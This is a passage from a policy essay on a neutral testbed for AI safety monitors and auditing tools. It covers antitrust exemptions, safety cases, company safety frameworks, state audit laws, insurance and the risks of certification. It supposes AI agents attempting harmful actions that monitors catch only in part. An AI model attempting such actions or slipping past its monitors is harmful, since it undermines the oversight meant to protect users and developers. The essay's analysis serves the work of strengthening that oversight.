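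American antitrust enforcers seem to accept such work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* concludes that they consider existing law flexible enough for joint testing and sharing threat information, though the facts of each arrangement matter. The usual precedent is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reassured companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks.

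Officials are much less willing to grant an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the companies were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers, and compared this to "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need a waiver and had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Two days later, Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward said the department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked to meet. No updated guidance had come to light by early December.

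Some lawyers still want a change in the law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint safety testing even when it is clearly beneficial. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bipartisan bill that would exempt some collaboration on security risks from antitrust law. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* contains a version of the exemption, which covers information and assistance exchanged in good faith and some coordinated delays. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), price fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before acting together and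 bear the burden of proof.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Whether to have one was still undecided in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts. Most respondents opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought a Supreme Court decision might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. If that is right, a testbed's operators should be able to defend it on competitive grounds, and they have a good argument, because comparable results help buyers choose between rival methods.

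Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the claim relies largely on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and public replies from the other companies' leaders the same day. The suit doesn't concern joint testing, but it shows how little evidence plaintiffs may need to allege an agreement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can give a testbed some protection. If a joint research venture notifies the authorities, courts apply the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover their actual losses instead of three times as much.

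The table applies these principles to a testbed.

| What developers might do together | Likely antitrust risk | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for tests and test models | Low | Let any developer join on the same terms |
| Share attacks and technical weaknesses | Low | Leave out prices, customers and product plans |
| Discuss unreleased models in order to plan rounds | Higher | Each developer tells only the operator |
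| Agree to use only methods that have passed | Higher | Each developer decides for itself |
| Agree to delay releases until a method passes | Highest | Leave the decision to lawmakers or a regulator |

### What could give a result force

The director of the hurricane centre had to accept, defer or reject each method, but no AI developer has to respond to a testbed's results. An operator could start by asking each sponsor to promise to say publicly, within 90 days of a method passing, whether it will use the method and, if not, why. The sponsors would answer separately, so this should create little antitrust risk.

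Results would matter more if developers needed them for a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the arguments that safety cases usually contain: that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Tests of monitors would bear on the argument about safeguards, and tests of auditing tools on whether the model is likely to attempt harm. Suppose a developer expects its agents to attempt ten harmful actions a year. Its monitor caught 90% of attempts in a test, but the test could only rule out rates below 80%. A cautious developer would assume in its safety case that two of the ten get through, rather than one.

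Twelve AI companies have also published safety frameworks explaining how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that combined the strongest commitments of all twelve would have scored 54%. The criteria come largely from an earlier proposal by one of the researchers, and the scores cover what companies wrote rather than what they do. But the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues describe is a real problem, because many frameworks promise only that a company "may consider" an important step, and nobody can tell whether it has kept such a promise.

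A testbed could make these promises more precise. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each danger threshold with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For example, a company could promise to release a model above a certain level of hacking ability only with a monitor that caught at least 80% of attacks in the testbed's latest round.

Such a promise could have legal consequences. Companies can show they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A numerical promise would make violations easier to identify, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against one.

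Several other measures concern audits. Kalkar and colleagues give the details of the state and federal bills, and CNA (2026) gives the accord's dates.

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large developers, covering catastrophic risks | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations must show expertise, independence and documented methods to win state approval | Law; developers don't have to use one |
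| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot in which up to five organisations assess AI systems against state standards | Law |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Assessment of large developers every six months by licensed organisations | Bill |
| White House accord | An internal safety team and external auditor by 31 December 2026; a board committee's first review and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |

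These measures would give a testbed only indirect force. An auditor in Illinois who relies on a detector may have to defend that choice, and a result from a neutral testbed would be better support than the inventor's own paper. Kalkar and colleagues note that in many of the bills, legislators acknowledge a lack of standards for judging AI systems or the organisations that assess them, and rely on existing guidance instead. A testbed's results could be especially useful to California, which has to decide whether an organisation's documented methods are good enough. Connecticut's pilot is smaller and might be an easier place to try using such results first.

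Federal law is less certain. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Industry groups will probably resist. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a warning from NetChoice, a technology lobby, that a bill's audit and data-sharing rules could endanger trade secrets. Companies would find a testbed with sealed entries easier to accept than an audit, because it examines one method and needs none of their private records.

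The White House accord may prove less voluntary than it looks. On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo on how companies should manage their use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo cites the accord's call for rigorous internal controls and that companies should be ready to answer prosecutors' questions about their tools. The department insisted that it would not become a general regulator of AI, but a company that kept using a monitor that had failed a neutral test could have trouble explaining that decision to a prosecutor.

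Insurers could encourage developers to adopt a monitor by charging them less, without a legal requirement. Suppose an insurer expects a developer to have a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million claim, an average loss of $2 million a year. If a monitor prevented 80% of such claims, the average loss would fall to $400,000, and the insurer could offer a large discount to developers that use it. But insurers have little history of such claims, so they can't yet tell whether a monitor that catches 80% of attacks in a test would prevent 80% of losses.

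### When a passing result does harm

The more people trust a result, the more damage it can do when they rely on it for something the operator never tested. A monitor might pass a test on agents that write code, and a bank might then use it to watch agents that move money. An operator should therefore limit each finding to what it tested, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, and print the tested models, tasks and attacks on the certificate, because few buyers will read the full report.

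A developer may also drop other precautions once a safeguard is certified. Suppose two independent checks each miss 20% of harmful actions, so that together they miss 4%. If the developer removes one because the other has passed a neutral test, the share of harmful actions missed rises to 20%, even though the certified monitor works as well as the operator reported. Safety cases should cover all the safeguards in use, so that auditors notice when one is removed.

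Certification can also exclude better methods. If a law or contract lists approved detectors by name, a better one released the next month won't help anyone comply. Certification can also favor large developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle it, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Ferguson's suspicion of moat digging applies here too, because established companies could defend a list of their own products as a safety measure.

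Lawmakers and buyers should therefore specify performance instead of naming products. A rule might accept any monitor that catches at least 80% of attacks and wrongly flags no more than 5% of harmless actions in a neutral test from the past year. The testbed's operator would need to run test rounds often enough for a new method to qualify within a few months, and to offer small teams free or cheap entry. The rule should also let a developer use an untested method alongside an approved one, or nobody will learn how new methods perform in practice.

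Even a performance rule could lead most developers to buy the same top-ranked monitor. Attackers would then have one system to study, and a single flaw could affect all of these developers. An insurer that had given them all a discount might receive their claims in the same week. Developers could reduce this danger by combining two methods that fail on different cases, and they could use the operator's results to find such pairs.
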